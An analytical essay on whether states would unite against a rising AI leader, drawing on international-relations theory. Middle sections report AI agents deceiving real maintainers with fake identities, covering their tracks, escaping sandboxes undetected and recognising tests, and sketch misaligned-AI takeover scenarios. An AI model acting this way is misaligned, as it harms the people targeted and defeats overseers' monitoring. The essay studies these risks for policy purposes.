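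Stephen Walt agrees that states usually resist, but he argues that they resist the most threatening state, which is not always the strongest. He judges how threatening a state is by its total power, its nearness, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This helps explain why most rich countries sided with the United States during the Cold War. The Soviet Union was the weaker of the two superpowers, but it had a huge army next to western Europe.

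Nearness can also frighten a small state into submission. In the winter of 415 BCE, Athens and Syracuse both wanted the Sicilian town of Camarina as an ally. As The American Interest's *Do states align with or against the power they fear the most?* (2017) recounts, the speaker for Syracuse warned that Athens was far away, while Syracuse was close enough to take revenge. The Athenian envoy argued instead that a large neighbour was the main danger to Camarina. The town declared itself neutral.

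A leader might face no coalition if states ally against the most threatening state rather than the most powerful one. Suppose the leader's six rivals in the running example are three pairs of hostile neighbours. If one state in each pair allies with the leader for protection against its neighbour, all three are balancing in Walt's sense, but the leader's side has 62.5 units. Kaufman and colleagues would call these alliances bandwagoning, because they help the one state that could dominate everyone.

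### Counting states or looking at results

The historian Paul Schroeder objected in 1994 that European states often did not balance. Some ignored the danger or declared neutrality. Others joined the stronger side, or tried to remove the source of conflict through an agreement that bound everyone. Spain, Prussia, Austria and Russia were each allied with Napoleon's France at some point.

Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, thinks resistance should be judged by whether the strongest state becomes less secure, not by how many states resist, just as analysts judge a firm by its profits and not by the number of goods it sells. Denmark and Saxony sided with Napoleon, but neither could do much to keep France safe. Austria fought him almost alone in 1809. Russia did the same in 1812, apart from the war already under way in Spain and Portugal. French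 security was repeatedly at risk, although most states were not resisting at the time.

By this standard, a hundred small countries denouncing an AI leader would matter little if every country with chip factories and a strong army stayed out. One determined opponent with AI almost as good as the leader's might be able to stop the leader.

But looking only at results makes Waltz's theory too easy to confirm. Russia fought in 1812 because Napoleon had invaded it, and almost any theory would predict that a large country would resist invasion. Waltz's theory helps predict the response to an AI leader only if states also act before the leader attacks them.

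### The security curve

Fiammenghi's theory describes how a state's security changes as its power grows. He defines power as a state's capabilities relative to those of other states, and security as its probability of survival.

A weak state becomes safer as it grows. Its allies welcome the extra strength, and its enemies don't yet think it dangerous enough to organise against. Once its allies have all the protection they need, they start to worry more about its control over them than about their old enemies, and some leave. Neutral states realise they may soon have to submit to it, so they join its opponents. When these losses outweigh the gains, the state has passed its security threshold, and more power makes it less safe. Germany was much stronger in 1905 than in 1887, but it was safer in 1887, when Bismarck's web of agreements protected it.

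If the state keeps growing anyway, it may pass the absolute security threshold, beyond which no coalition can defeat it. Its opponents then have little choice but to side with it, and the state becomes safer again.

Fiammenghi puts the security threshold at about one-third of the military capabilities in the system, a figure he calls preliminary. He thinks it should be higher when there are only two great powers. That case may be more relevant if the United States and China are the only serious contenders in AI. The absolute threshold is in principle 50%, the same as the combined-power requirement, but he lowers it to 45% because alliances have drawbacks.

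In the earlier formula for the share of power a leader needs, 45% corresponds to an opposition that fights at about 82% of its full strength. The weak coalition in the basic example fights at only 30%, so a leader could overcome it with about 23% of world power, which is below the level at which Fiammenghi expects balancing to start. If the opposition were that weak, no coalition could defeat the leader by the time others began to unite, so the leader could avoid the dangerous stretch of the curve.

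If Fiammenghi's figures are right, a leader with 25% of world power could grow to a third without provoking a coalition. From there, its power relative to everyone else's combined would have to grow by 64% to reach a 45% share, or double to reach half. The table shows how long this would take at different growth rates.

| Growth of the leader's power relative to everyone else's | From one-third to 45% | From one-third to half |
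|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 17 years | 23 years |
| 10% a year | 5 years | 7 years |
| Doubles every year | 8.5 months | 1 year |
| Doubles every month | 3 weeks | 1 month |

At 3% a year, governments would have time to argue, sign treaties and build weapons, but at the speed in the last row they would hardly have time to meet. Fiammenghi accepts that balancing fails when a leader rises too fast for others to oppose it effectively. The table extends his argument by adding time, which his curve does not include.

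The table also assumes that the others do nothing until the leader has a third of all power. If they could see that the leader's power was about to start doubling every month, they would have good reason to act at once, just as the two states in the earlier model should attack their faster-growing neighbour while they still can.

A leader that only wanted to be safe could stop at one-third. Fiammenghi thinks this is why Britain and Russia were restrained after Napoleon's defeat in 1815, when both were close to the safest point on the curve. An AI leader might find it harder to stop. Other states can see whether a country has annexed its neighbours, but they would struggle to check that a developer had stopped improving its AI. The leader would gain less by holding back if other states were going to treat it as a threat anyway.

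### Five centuries of alliances

Fiammenghi takes his figure of one-third from a 2005 study by Jack Levy and William Thompson. They compared the concentration of land-based military power in Europe between 1495 and 1999 with the alliances the great powers made. According to their 2007 summary in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leading land powers.

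Being the strongest was therefore not enough to provoke a coalition. The leader with 25 units is below the level at which European states typically united. The relationship is also only probabilistic, so a state with 40% might face no coalition while one with 30% does.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found a very different pattern at sea over the same five centuries. As power in the global maritime system became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became rarer and smaller. The great powers allied with the leader more often than against it, and the alliances with it were larger.

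*Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) argues that states care most about their territory and their political system, and that the greatest danger to both is a large army that can cross the border, occupy the country and replace its government. Sea powers usually have smaller armies and more interest in trade than in conquering other great powers. Other countries may resent a sea power's control of markets, but they fear invasion much more. Countries also gain from siding with a leading sea power, which can protect them from a strong neighbour and give them access to its trade.

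Sea powers did sometimes face coalitions, as when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain during the American War of Independence. Levy and Thompson found that such coalitions usually formed in response to a specific threat, not to the sea power's overall strength. They write, in a line quoted by Fiammenghi, that the threat from dominant land powers comes from "who they are", and the threat from dominant global powers from "what they do".

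Fiammenghi is not persuaded by the maritime data. The study counts Portugal and the Netherlands among the leading powers, and he finds it odd to expect a coalition against countries that were nowhere near hegemony. Without them, most of the evidence comes from Britain and the United States. Both were sea powers, but water also separated them from most of their rivals, and both had elected legislatures for much of the period. With only two countries, it is hard to tell which of these traits kept coalitions from forming.

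### Systems outside Europe

Waltz developed his theory mainly from European history. Kaufman and colleagues tested it on eight cases from elsewhere or from before the modern period:

- Assyria and the ancient Middle East
- the Greek city-states and Persia
- the rise of Rome during the Mediterranean crisis of about 201 BCE
- Rome's constitution and its expansion
- ancient India
- ancient China
- the Americas between 1400 and 1800
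- East Asia between 1300 and 1900

They asked whether one state came to dominate most of each system, and whether others had tried to prevent this by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying the leader. Even failed attempts could count as support for the theory.

Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, calls it a puzzle that balancing prevented hegemony in Europe for a thousand years but failed in other continental systems. Hegemony emerged repeatedly in those other systems. In China, for example, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE.

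Eight cases that include Assyria, Rome and Qin might overstate how often one state wins, because historians are drawn to great empires. The same book surveys more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years, and according to Oxford University Press (2019), balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. That still counts against the theory that balance is the normal outcome, but it doesn't show that hegemony is normal either.

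Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why balancing fails. Each state would prefer to leave the resisting to others, and states may be unsure which of them is the real danger. Efforts to bring down one dominant state can also help another become dominant. Something similar could happen if governments that feared an American lead in AI came to depend on Chinese systems, or the other way round.

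They also mention that Europe had an advantage because, when a state in the middle became too strong, new powers from the edge of the system, such as Russia and later the United States, joined in against it. Today's system already covers the whole world, so no outside states are left to bring in. New AI developers might fill that role, but they would need chips and electricity that the leader did not control.

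The hegemons in these cases dominated regions, never the world, and Kaufman and colleagues count a system as dominated if one state controls most of it. The cases show that coalitions often fail to stop the strongest state in a region, but regional dominance is a much lower threshold than the one Bostrom sets.

Daniel Nexon, a political scientist who reviewed this and three other books, writes in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence refutes the stronger versions of the theory, but that a weaker version might hold if it claims only that states feel pressure to balance, not that a balance will result. His *The Balance of Power in the Balance* suggests studying balancing as a separate subject instead of treating it as part of one school of thought.

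So nobody can count on a coalition forming against an AI leader just because it would be in most states' interest. The European results give some reason to expect one, but they come from one group of neighbouring states that fought each other mainly over land. Levy and Thompson write that the European and maritime patterns probably do not apply to other systems of states.

### American power after 1991

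The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States far stronger than any other country. G. John Ikenberry writes that American spending on military research and development reached about 80% of the world total. Waltz and the political scientist Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would rise to counter the United States, but no opposing alliance of great powers formed. Layne later admitted that the predictions had been wrong, although he thought China's rise might gradually be fulfilling them.

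Fiammenghi argues that the United States had already passed the absolute threshold, beyond which resistance is pointless. The Soviet Union had roughly balanced the United States while American power was rising. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States was suddenly beyond the dangerous part of the curve without having had to cross it. A leading AI might also skip that part by suddenly disabling its strongest rival, though its other rivals would know who was responsible.

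This explanation depends heavily on how we measure power. By its share of world output, the United States is below even the security threshold, and it can be above 45% only if we count military strength. Under this explanation, no coalition could have defeated the United States, but a leader past the absolute threshold would not necessarily rule anyone.

China's behaviour fits poorly with the idea that resistance was hopeless. It did not organise an alliance against the United States in the 1990s, but it spent the following decades building up its own economy and armed forces. Fiammenghi's theory gives little weight to this kind of build-up, known as internal balancing, because he measures power relative to other states and assumes that they can arm too. Yet a country that grows faster than the leader gains on the leader. China needed decades to do so, and a leading AI might not give its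 rivals that long.

Levy and Thompson attribute this to the United States being a sea power with no plans to annex other great powers. Walt's criteria also help explain it, since the country is an ocean away from most of the states that might have opposed it. Many of those states also wanted American help against their neighbours. The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* quotes an argument that American protection reduces military competition in important regions, and that China's neighbours are too weak to balance against China without it. These countries resemble the states in the earlier example that ally with the leader against a neighbouring rival.

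Other scholars think that states did balance against the United States, but through "soft balancing", which means working together to restrain a country without forming a military alliance against it. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that his country's entire foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power. Kaufman and colleagues cite Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander, who reply that soft balancing is no different from ordinary diplomatic friction. France remained an American ally throughout, so Lieber and Alexander seem to be right. Diplomatic statements and votes would do little to stop an AI leader unless they led to something stronger, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

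If other states did not unite against the United States because it was too strong to resist, a leading AI would want to become that strong as quickly as it could. If they held back because it seemed harmless or useful, the AI would do better to offer trade and protection and avoid frightening anyone, though it could try both approaches at once.

### Whether an AI leader would resemble a land power or a sea power

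None of these studies is about AI, so any answer is an inference from how states have behaved.

An AI company that sells its services worldwide looks much more like a sea power than a land power. It seeks customers rather than territory, and those customers gain from the trade. If governments treated it as they have treated leading sea powers, they would be more likely to make deals with it than to unite against it, perhaps increasingly so as its market share grew. The company's own government might be the exception, because the company would rival its authority at home.

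A state that led in AI could resemble a sea power, selling AI services and protecting its allies, or a continental power, using AI to build an army and threaten its neighbours. *By Land or by Sea* (Paine, 2025) describes continental hegemons such as China and Russia as wanting to divide the world into huge spheres of influence. An American government that used its lead in AI to claim its own sphere would lose much of the benefit of looking like a sea power.

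A misaligned AI would probably start by trading with people, since it would need them to supply hardware and electricity. If it wanted to run the world without people, it would eventually need their land, power stations and factories. It would then threaten them more than any land power has, because even Napoleon needed the people he conquered to pay taxes and serve in his armies.

The comparison with sea powers is limited because an AI company could turn from trade to conquest faster. A sea power would need a huge army to occupy a large country, and other governments would notice if it started to raise one. An AI company's systems could already be running in other countries' offices, factories and armed forces, and the software that did useful work there might also be able to take control. By Walt's criteria, the company would be very near and well placed to attack, even if its intentions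 seemed friendly.

Traders have become rulers before. The English East India Company began trading in Asia in the early 1600s, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest parts of India. By the mid-1800s, it governed most of the subcontinent with its own army of mainly Indian soldiers. Levy and Thompson's claim that sea powers pose little threat to territory applies mainly to other great powers, so few countries could rely on it if AI left most of them as far behind the leader as Bengal was behind Britain.

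## Recognising a rising AI as a common threat

Opponents of an AI leader could be slow to recognise the threat, as Bengal was with the East India Company, which traded there for more than a century before taking over tax collection. They would need to know that a dangerous capability exists, that it is growing fast, and that whoever holds it is hostile or has lost control of it. Each would also need to know that the others had recognised this.

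Opponents could easily learn some of these things without the rest. A spy might tell a foreign government that an American company has a much stronger model than it admits, but not whether the company can control it. Or everyone might agree that a model is out of control but think it too weak to do much harm.

Most opponents of a rising AI can't win alone, so each needs to know that the others have recognised the threat too. Suppose three governments are each certain that a misaligned AI is about to take over, and they can stop it only if all three act. Each would lose 15 by acting, whether or not it works, and 30 from a takeover. A government should then act only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that both of the others will. If it thinks each of the others has a 60% chance of having recognised the danger, independently of the other, the chance that both have is only 36%, so it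 doesn't act. If the other two reason in the same way, the AI takes over even though all three recognised the danger.

Public warnings help with this problem more than private ones, because everyone who hears a public warning knows that the others could hear it too. They may still doubt that the others believed it.

### Why states tolerate rising powers

Established powers could stop a rising state most easily while it is still weak, but they often leave it alone. Treistman (2017), in *The Preemptive Paradox*, argues that they worry more about rivals who can hurt them now. In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain and France concentrated on each other while Prussia became a great power. The United States came to dominate its own region without resistance from the existing powers. There were exceptions; Austria and Russia, for example, tried to hold Prussia back. But if Treistman is right, the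 American and Chinese governments might be too worried about each other to pay much attention to an AI company, or to a misaligned AI working inside one.

The political scientist David Edelstein attributes this tolerance to how far ahead leaders look. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), he argues that a rising state's long-term intentions are uncertain, partly because its present leaders don't know what their successors will want. Resisting it requires sacrifices now to guard against a threat that may never appear, while cooperating brings immediate benefits, such as trade or help against a more urgent enemy. Leaders who care mostly about the next few years will usually cooperate. A rising state that thinks further ahead has good reason to encourage this cooperation and avoid alarming anyone until it is stronger.

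Savic and Shirkey reach a similar view with formal models in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*. They point out that harmless and hostile challengers both have reason to say they are harmless, and that a sincere government can change its mind or lose office. An AI company's founders could likewise mean well but later lose control of the company or its models.

Savic and Shirkey also find that states are more likely to put off resisting than to leave it to others. In the 1930s, Britain and France hoped that rearmament would leave them better able to confront Germany in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938. Delay helps only if the opponents gain strength faster than the leader, which would be unlikely if the leader were an AI that was rapidly improving itself.

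How a rising power justifies itself also affects whether other states unite against it. In *When Right Makes Might* (2018), the political scientist Stacie Goddard examines why no coalition stopped Prussia between 1864 and 1871, when it defeated Denmark, Austria and France and united most of Germany. She argues that Prussia justified its expansion by rules that the other powers already accepted. When Prussia went to war with Denmark in 1864 over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, its chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, told other governments that Prussia was enforcing a treaty Denmark had broken. He could also appeal to German national feeling. These arguments made Prussia's aims seem limited, and they put Britain in an awkward position because it had signed the treaty itself.

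Britain's army was too small to fight Prussia on land without French help, so Prussia's arguments may have been more an excuse for British inaction than a cause of it. Still, whoever leads in AI could use the same method. The American government might describe its lead in AI to allies as protection against China and to poor countries as a source of cheap medicine. A misaligned AI could give each official it worked for a different reassuring account. People can compare public statements more easily now than in 1864, but they can't compare private conversations with an AI unless somebody shares them.

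### The case for waiting

Suppose stopping the leader now would do 10 units of harm, a takeover would do 100, and opponents put the chance that the leader is hostile at 5%. Even if a hostile leader were certain to succeed, the expected harm from waiting would be 5% of 100, or 5 units, so waiting looks better than acting. Acting would look better only if they put the chance of hostility above 10%.

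If the leader then behaves well for years, whether its opponents should lower their estimate of the risk depends on what a hostile leader would have done. A hostile leader with a 20% chance of giving itself away each year would have only a 33% chance of getting through five years undetected, so five good years should reduce the estimate from 5% to about 1.7%. But if a hostile leader would behave perfectly until it was strong enough to win, the estimate should stay at 5%. Opponents will be tempted to lower it anyway, and if they wrongly assumed a 20% chance of a slip each year, they would think the risk was a third of what it really was.

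Opponents can also wait and act later. Suppose they put the chance of hostility at 20%, so that never acting has an expected loss of 20. Acting now is better if it means a loss of only 10. But they could instead act only if the leader revealed its hostility, by which time it would be stronger and stopping it might mean a loss of 40. Waiting is then the best choice only if they have more than an 83% chance of getting a warning in time.

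Stopping the leader would also mean giving up whatever it provides. If its AI were worth 15 to its potential opponents, they would lose 25 in total by stopping it, so they would have to put the chance of hostility above 25% before acting. The more an economy depends on the leader's AI, the higher this threshold becomes. A leader could therefore become more dangerous to its opponents even as they become less likely to stop it. Even politicians who want strict controls want to keep the benefits. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warns of a "dangerous tipping point" but also expects AI to improve healthcare and create good jobs.

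### Capabilities that outsiders cannot see

Savic and Shirkey conclude that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities is a bigger problem than uncertainty about its intentions, though governments tend to worry most about intentions. A government can prepare a response of the right size without being sure it will need one, but only if it knows how strong the rival is. They give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. President Reagan never came to trust Soviet intentions, but he could sign because each side could check what the other was doing with its missiles.

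AI is harder to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't tell from the count how capable the models running on them are. Outsiders also can't freely test a model that its developer holds back. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers its Mythos 5 model only by invitation, through a programme for defensive security work.

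Outsiders have some information about unreleased models, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes them. But the company acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that independent testers are also struggling, because of fast development and the rising cost of compute, so a model able to hack companies could reach the public before anyone knew what it could do.

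### The July 2026 incident

People can see an AI do something alarming and still disagree about what it means. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, was measuring how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network. It gave them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

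In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

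The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It discovered the attack on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised actions began, because its security team noticed data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour.

The test conditions make this hard to interpret. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not say for certain whether the main agent knew it was dealing with real people.

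The follow-up investigation makes it less reassuring that the agent may have thought it was in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problems were worst in Mythos 5.

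AISI concluded that Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task it had been given, so the incident doesn't show that it wanted power. It is evidence of an uncontrolled AI more than of a hostile one. Opponents might find it harder to unite against an uncontrolled AI, because its developer could promise to fix the problem. But a much more capable AI that ignored limits in the same way could be as dangerous as one that set out to take power.

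Developers can also miss such failures for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It concluded that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

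### Models that recognise tests

Opponents who wait for warning signs need to be able to see them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) presents AISI's findings on how well monitors can catch an AI doing something undesirable. Many of the properties that make such detection possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

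A monitor is often another AI that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Written reasoning is less useful to a monitor if the agent can do difficult work without it. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

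AISI also tested whether models could escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach and do, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves.

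A model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without changing what it does, so another measurement may be more relevant. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit that looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

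The same doubt applies to the best news about the July incident, that newer models behaved better when researchers repeated the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. If training explains it, the risk has fallen, but if awareness does, the models may still misbehave when they don't think they are being tested.

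### How the public and governments responded

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports.

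Calls for regulation were growing louder in Britain by late October, according to the journalist Ros Taylor in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026). But the public was getting a mixed message, as Axios had reported in September in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that models might be getting both safer and harder to monitor.

The strongest official response came on 30 November, two days before AISI published its findings on monitoring. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from AISI. The institute believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable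 systems.

Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. He set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four principles for the agreement: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the public can be confident that AI does good. Burnham also asked AISI to publish its letter, so that other governments could read the warning and know that their counterparts could read it too.

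Ifeng published a detailed account of the December findings in Chinese the morning after AISI released them. It noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both reported their own latest models were harder to monitor. Chinese and Western officials could therefore read much the same evidence, though they might draw different conclusions.

### Whether smaller failures would give enough warning

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but he doubts they would be enough to prevent one. In Cold Takes, he compares a takeover to a revolution or civil war. People who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. When they see a chance to succeed together, they can go from quiet to open conflict very fast. In Tunisia, protests that began in December 2010 took about four weeks to drive out a president who had ruled for 23 years.

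In Karnofsky's scenario, scattered incidents occur while the misaligned AIs wait, but these incidents don't persuade the world to stop using AI. Even after the AIs have their own base and are clearly seeking independence, people may not realise how large the threat is.

The opposing view is that misaligned AIs would not all be patient enough for this. If 100 misaligned AIs each had an independent 1% chance of acting too early in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs in July, and an AI that reckless would probably expose itself long before it could take over the world. Unlike governments facing a revolution, developers can also put the same model through thousands of tests and read the transcripts.

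The 63% figure assumes that the AIs decide independently. A hundred copies of one model might all decide, for the same reasons, to wait, and the chance of an early mistake could then be close to 1%. Developers could also make the problem worse by retraining only the models that misbehave openly, because some of the models that passed would be safe and others would be better at hiding their misbehaviour. People may get used to harmless incidents, or treat them as faults for developers to fix rather than reasons for governments to unite.

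For now, the opposing view has more evidence. The failures of 2026 were frequent enough for people to notice, and at least one government responded at the highest level. That would change if models became better at recognising tests and avoiding monitors before developers had made them trustworthy.

But failures like these would give no warning about a state or company whose AI followed instructions exactly. Opponents of that state or company would have to judge its leaders' intentions, as Prussia's neighbours did.

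## Whether a coalition could form and act in time

Governments that have recognised a dangerous AI leader still have to agree on a response and carry it out. A coalition can succeed only if

time to recognise + time to agree + time to act < time until no coalition can win

Suppose the leader has 10% of world power, one-ninth as much as everyone else combined. That ratio has to grow ninefold before the leader holds half, which takes about 3.2 doublings. The leader reaches half after about 19 months if the ratio doubles every six months, or after about six months if it doubles every two.

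| Time at six-month doublings | Time at two-month doublings | Leader's share | Part of everyone else's strength needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | 10% | 11% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 18% | 22% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 31% | 44% |
| 18 months | 6 months | 47% | 89% |
| 19 months | 6.3 months | 50% | 100% |

At the start, one or two great powers could match the leader. After three doublings, almost the whole world would have to fight at full strength to match it. Delay therefore leaves the coalition with a harder task and less time. If opponents waited until the leader had a third of world power, the point at which Fiammenghi expects balancing to begin, they would have only one doubling left.

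A weak coalition has less time to act. The divided opposition in the earlier example has only 30% of its potential strength, and a leader on the six-month path would surpass it in less than nine months. Strong defences could delay when the leader could conquer everyone, but they would not help a coalition reach the leader's data centres and stop its growth.

### Leaving the work to others

Everyone threatened by a takeover would benefit from stopping it, including countries that did nothing to help. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, explains that this makes groups slow to act, because each member gets the benefit whether or not it contributes and so has a reason to leave the work to others. The problem grows with the size of the group. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of its own effort, while in a group of a million, each gets a millionth. Small groups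 can solve the problem by bargaining, but Olson warns that overcoming these difficulties "usually takes quite some time".

Suppose six governments would each gain 30 from stopping the leader, at a total cost of 60. None would act alone, but three could pay 20 each and come out 10 ahead. Each would rather pay nothing and still gain 30, so they could waste months arguing over who should pay. The three who paid would also have little leverage over the others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, they can't punish free riders by refusing to cooperate without harming themselves.

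If one of the governments stood to gain 70, it would pay the whole cost, and the rest would have no reason to contribute. This is why Olson expects small allies to leave the burden to big ones. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, support this with data from NATO and the United Nations, and conclude that an alliance still spends too little overall.

Free-riding may be less of a problem against an AI leader than these models suggest, because only a few countries matter. If the leader were a misaligned AI, the United States and China together could reach most of the world's AI hardware, and either might have enough at stake to act alone. Olson's other remedy is selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. A coalition could reserve advanced chips or protection against cyberattacks for countries that helped,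 if its members controlled enough of either.

A great power may also hold back because it expects to be relatively stronger once a threat and the states resisting it have exhausted each other, as Christensen and Snyder (1990) describe in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*. When Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Some British and French leaders later hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would fight to the finish. Similarly, China might leave the United States to fight a misaligned AI on American soil.

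In 1914, states followed their allies into war almost unconditionally, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging. They argue that governments then thought attack was easy, so they feared an ally could collapse before help arrived. In the 1930s, governments thought defence was easy, so they expected to have time to wait. Both beliefs were wrong. If governments came to think that AI made attack easy, they would probably form alliances faster, but one reckless member could then pull all the others into a war.

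Leaving other countries to restrain the leader also requires that they be able to do it. Smaller countries could not restrain the United States without China, so if the American state were the leader, China could not leave the job to them.

### Governments divided at home

Even a government that wants to resist may be unable to. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, says that states underbalance when they fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or respond too weakly. He thinks this is most likely in fragmented countries whose leaders face strong political constraints at home.

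Schweller later expanded the argument into a book, *Unanswered Threats*, which traces underbalancing to four causes, according to a review by Stangler (2012). A country is less willing to resist when its leaders disagree about the threat or are rivals. A divided society and an insecure government make it harder to raise money and soldiers. In the 1930s, British leaders put recovery at home ahead of alliances, and Neville Chamberlain stood to gain electorally from a peaceful solution. French politics was so split by class and ideology that governments could hardly decide anything.

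Stangler objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose with hindsight, and one of Schweller's cases suggests that it is not always fatal. Brazil and Argentina were divided and slow to respond to Paraguay in the 1860s but still won the war. They had several years to make up for their slow start, and a coalition facing a fast-growing AI might not have that long.

If an American company led in AI, the politicians who would have to restrain it might disagree about whether the company or China was the greater danger. They might also depend on the company for tax revenue or military software. They would probably be less divided if a foreign state led.

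### Fear of one's own allies

Countries may agree about the threat and still refuse to join forces because they fear what their allies would do after winning. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analyse this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each actor has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, a group with more than half the total power of the actors still present can eliminate everyone else. The losers never return, and their power does not pass to the winners. Nobody can make binding promises, so the winners may then turn on each other under the same rule.

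A coalition is self-enforcing if no group within it is both strong enough to eliminate the rest and itself self-enforcing. Two actors with unequal power cannot form a self-enforcing coalition, because the stronger would eliminate the weaker.

If four actors have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, a winning coalition needs more than 11, which is half the total. The three weaker actors have 12 together, so they can eliminate the strongest, and they can unite safely. Afterwards, none of them has more than half of the remaining 12, so none can eliminate the others alone. Any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse because the stronger could then eliminate it.

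Suppose the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10. The three weaker actors together have 13 of the total 23, which is again enough to win. But 7 is more than half of 13, so the actor with 7 could eliminate both of its allies after the victory. The other two therefore cannot safely join it.

In this second case, however, the leader does not come to rule everyone. The only coalition that is both winning and self-enforcing is 4, 7 and 10, which eliminates the actor with 2. Its members have 21 units between them, so the leader's 10 is just under half, too little to dominate the other two. Those two could outvote the leader with their combined 11, but the actor with 4 won't help remove the leader because it would then be left alone with the stronger actor, which has 7.

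A coalition against an AI leader could easily resemble the second case. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so if compute decided conflicts, it could overpower its allies once they had won. Captured resources could also make a safe coalition unsafe. If the actor with 5 in the first example took more than two units of the leader's data centres, it would be stronger than its two allies together. Allies would have to agree in advance on who would get the leader's hardware and models, or agree to destroy them, and negotiating this could take a long time.

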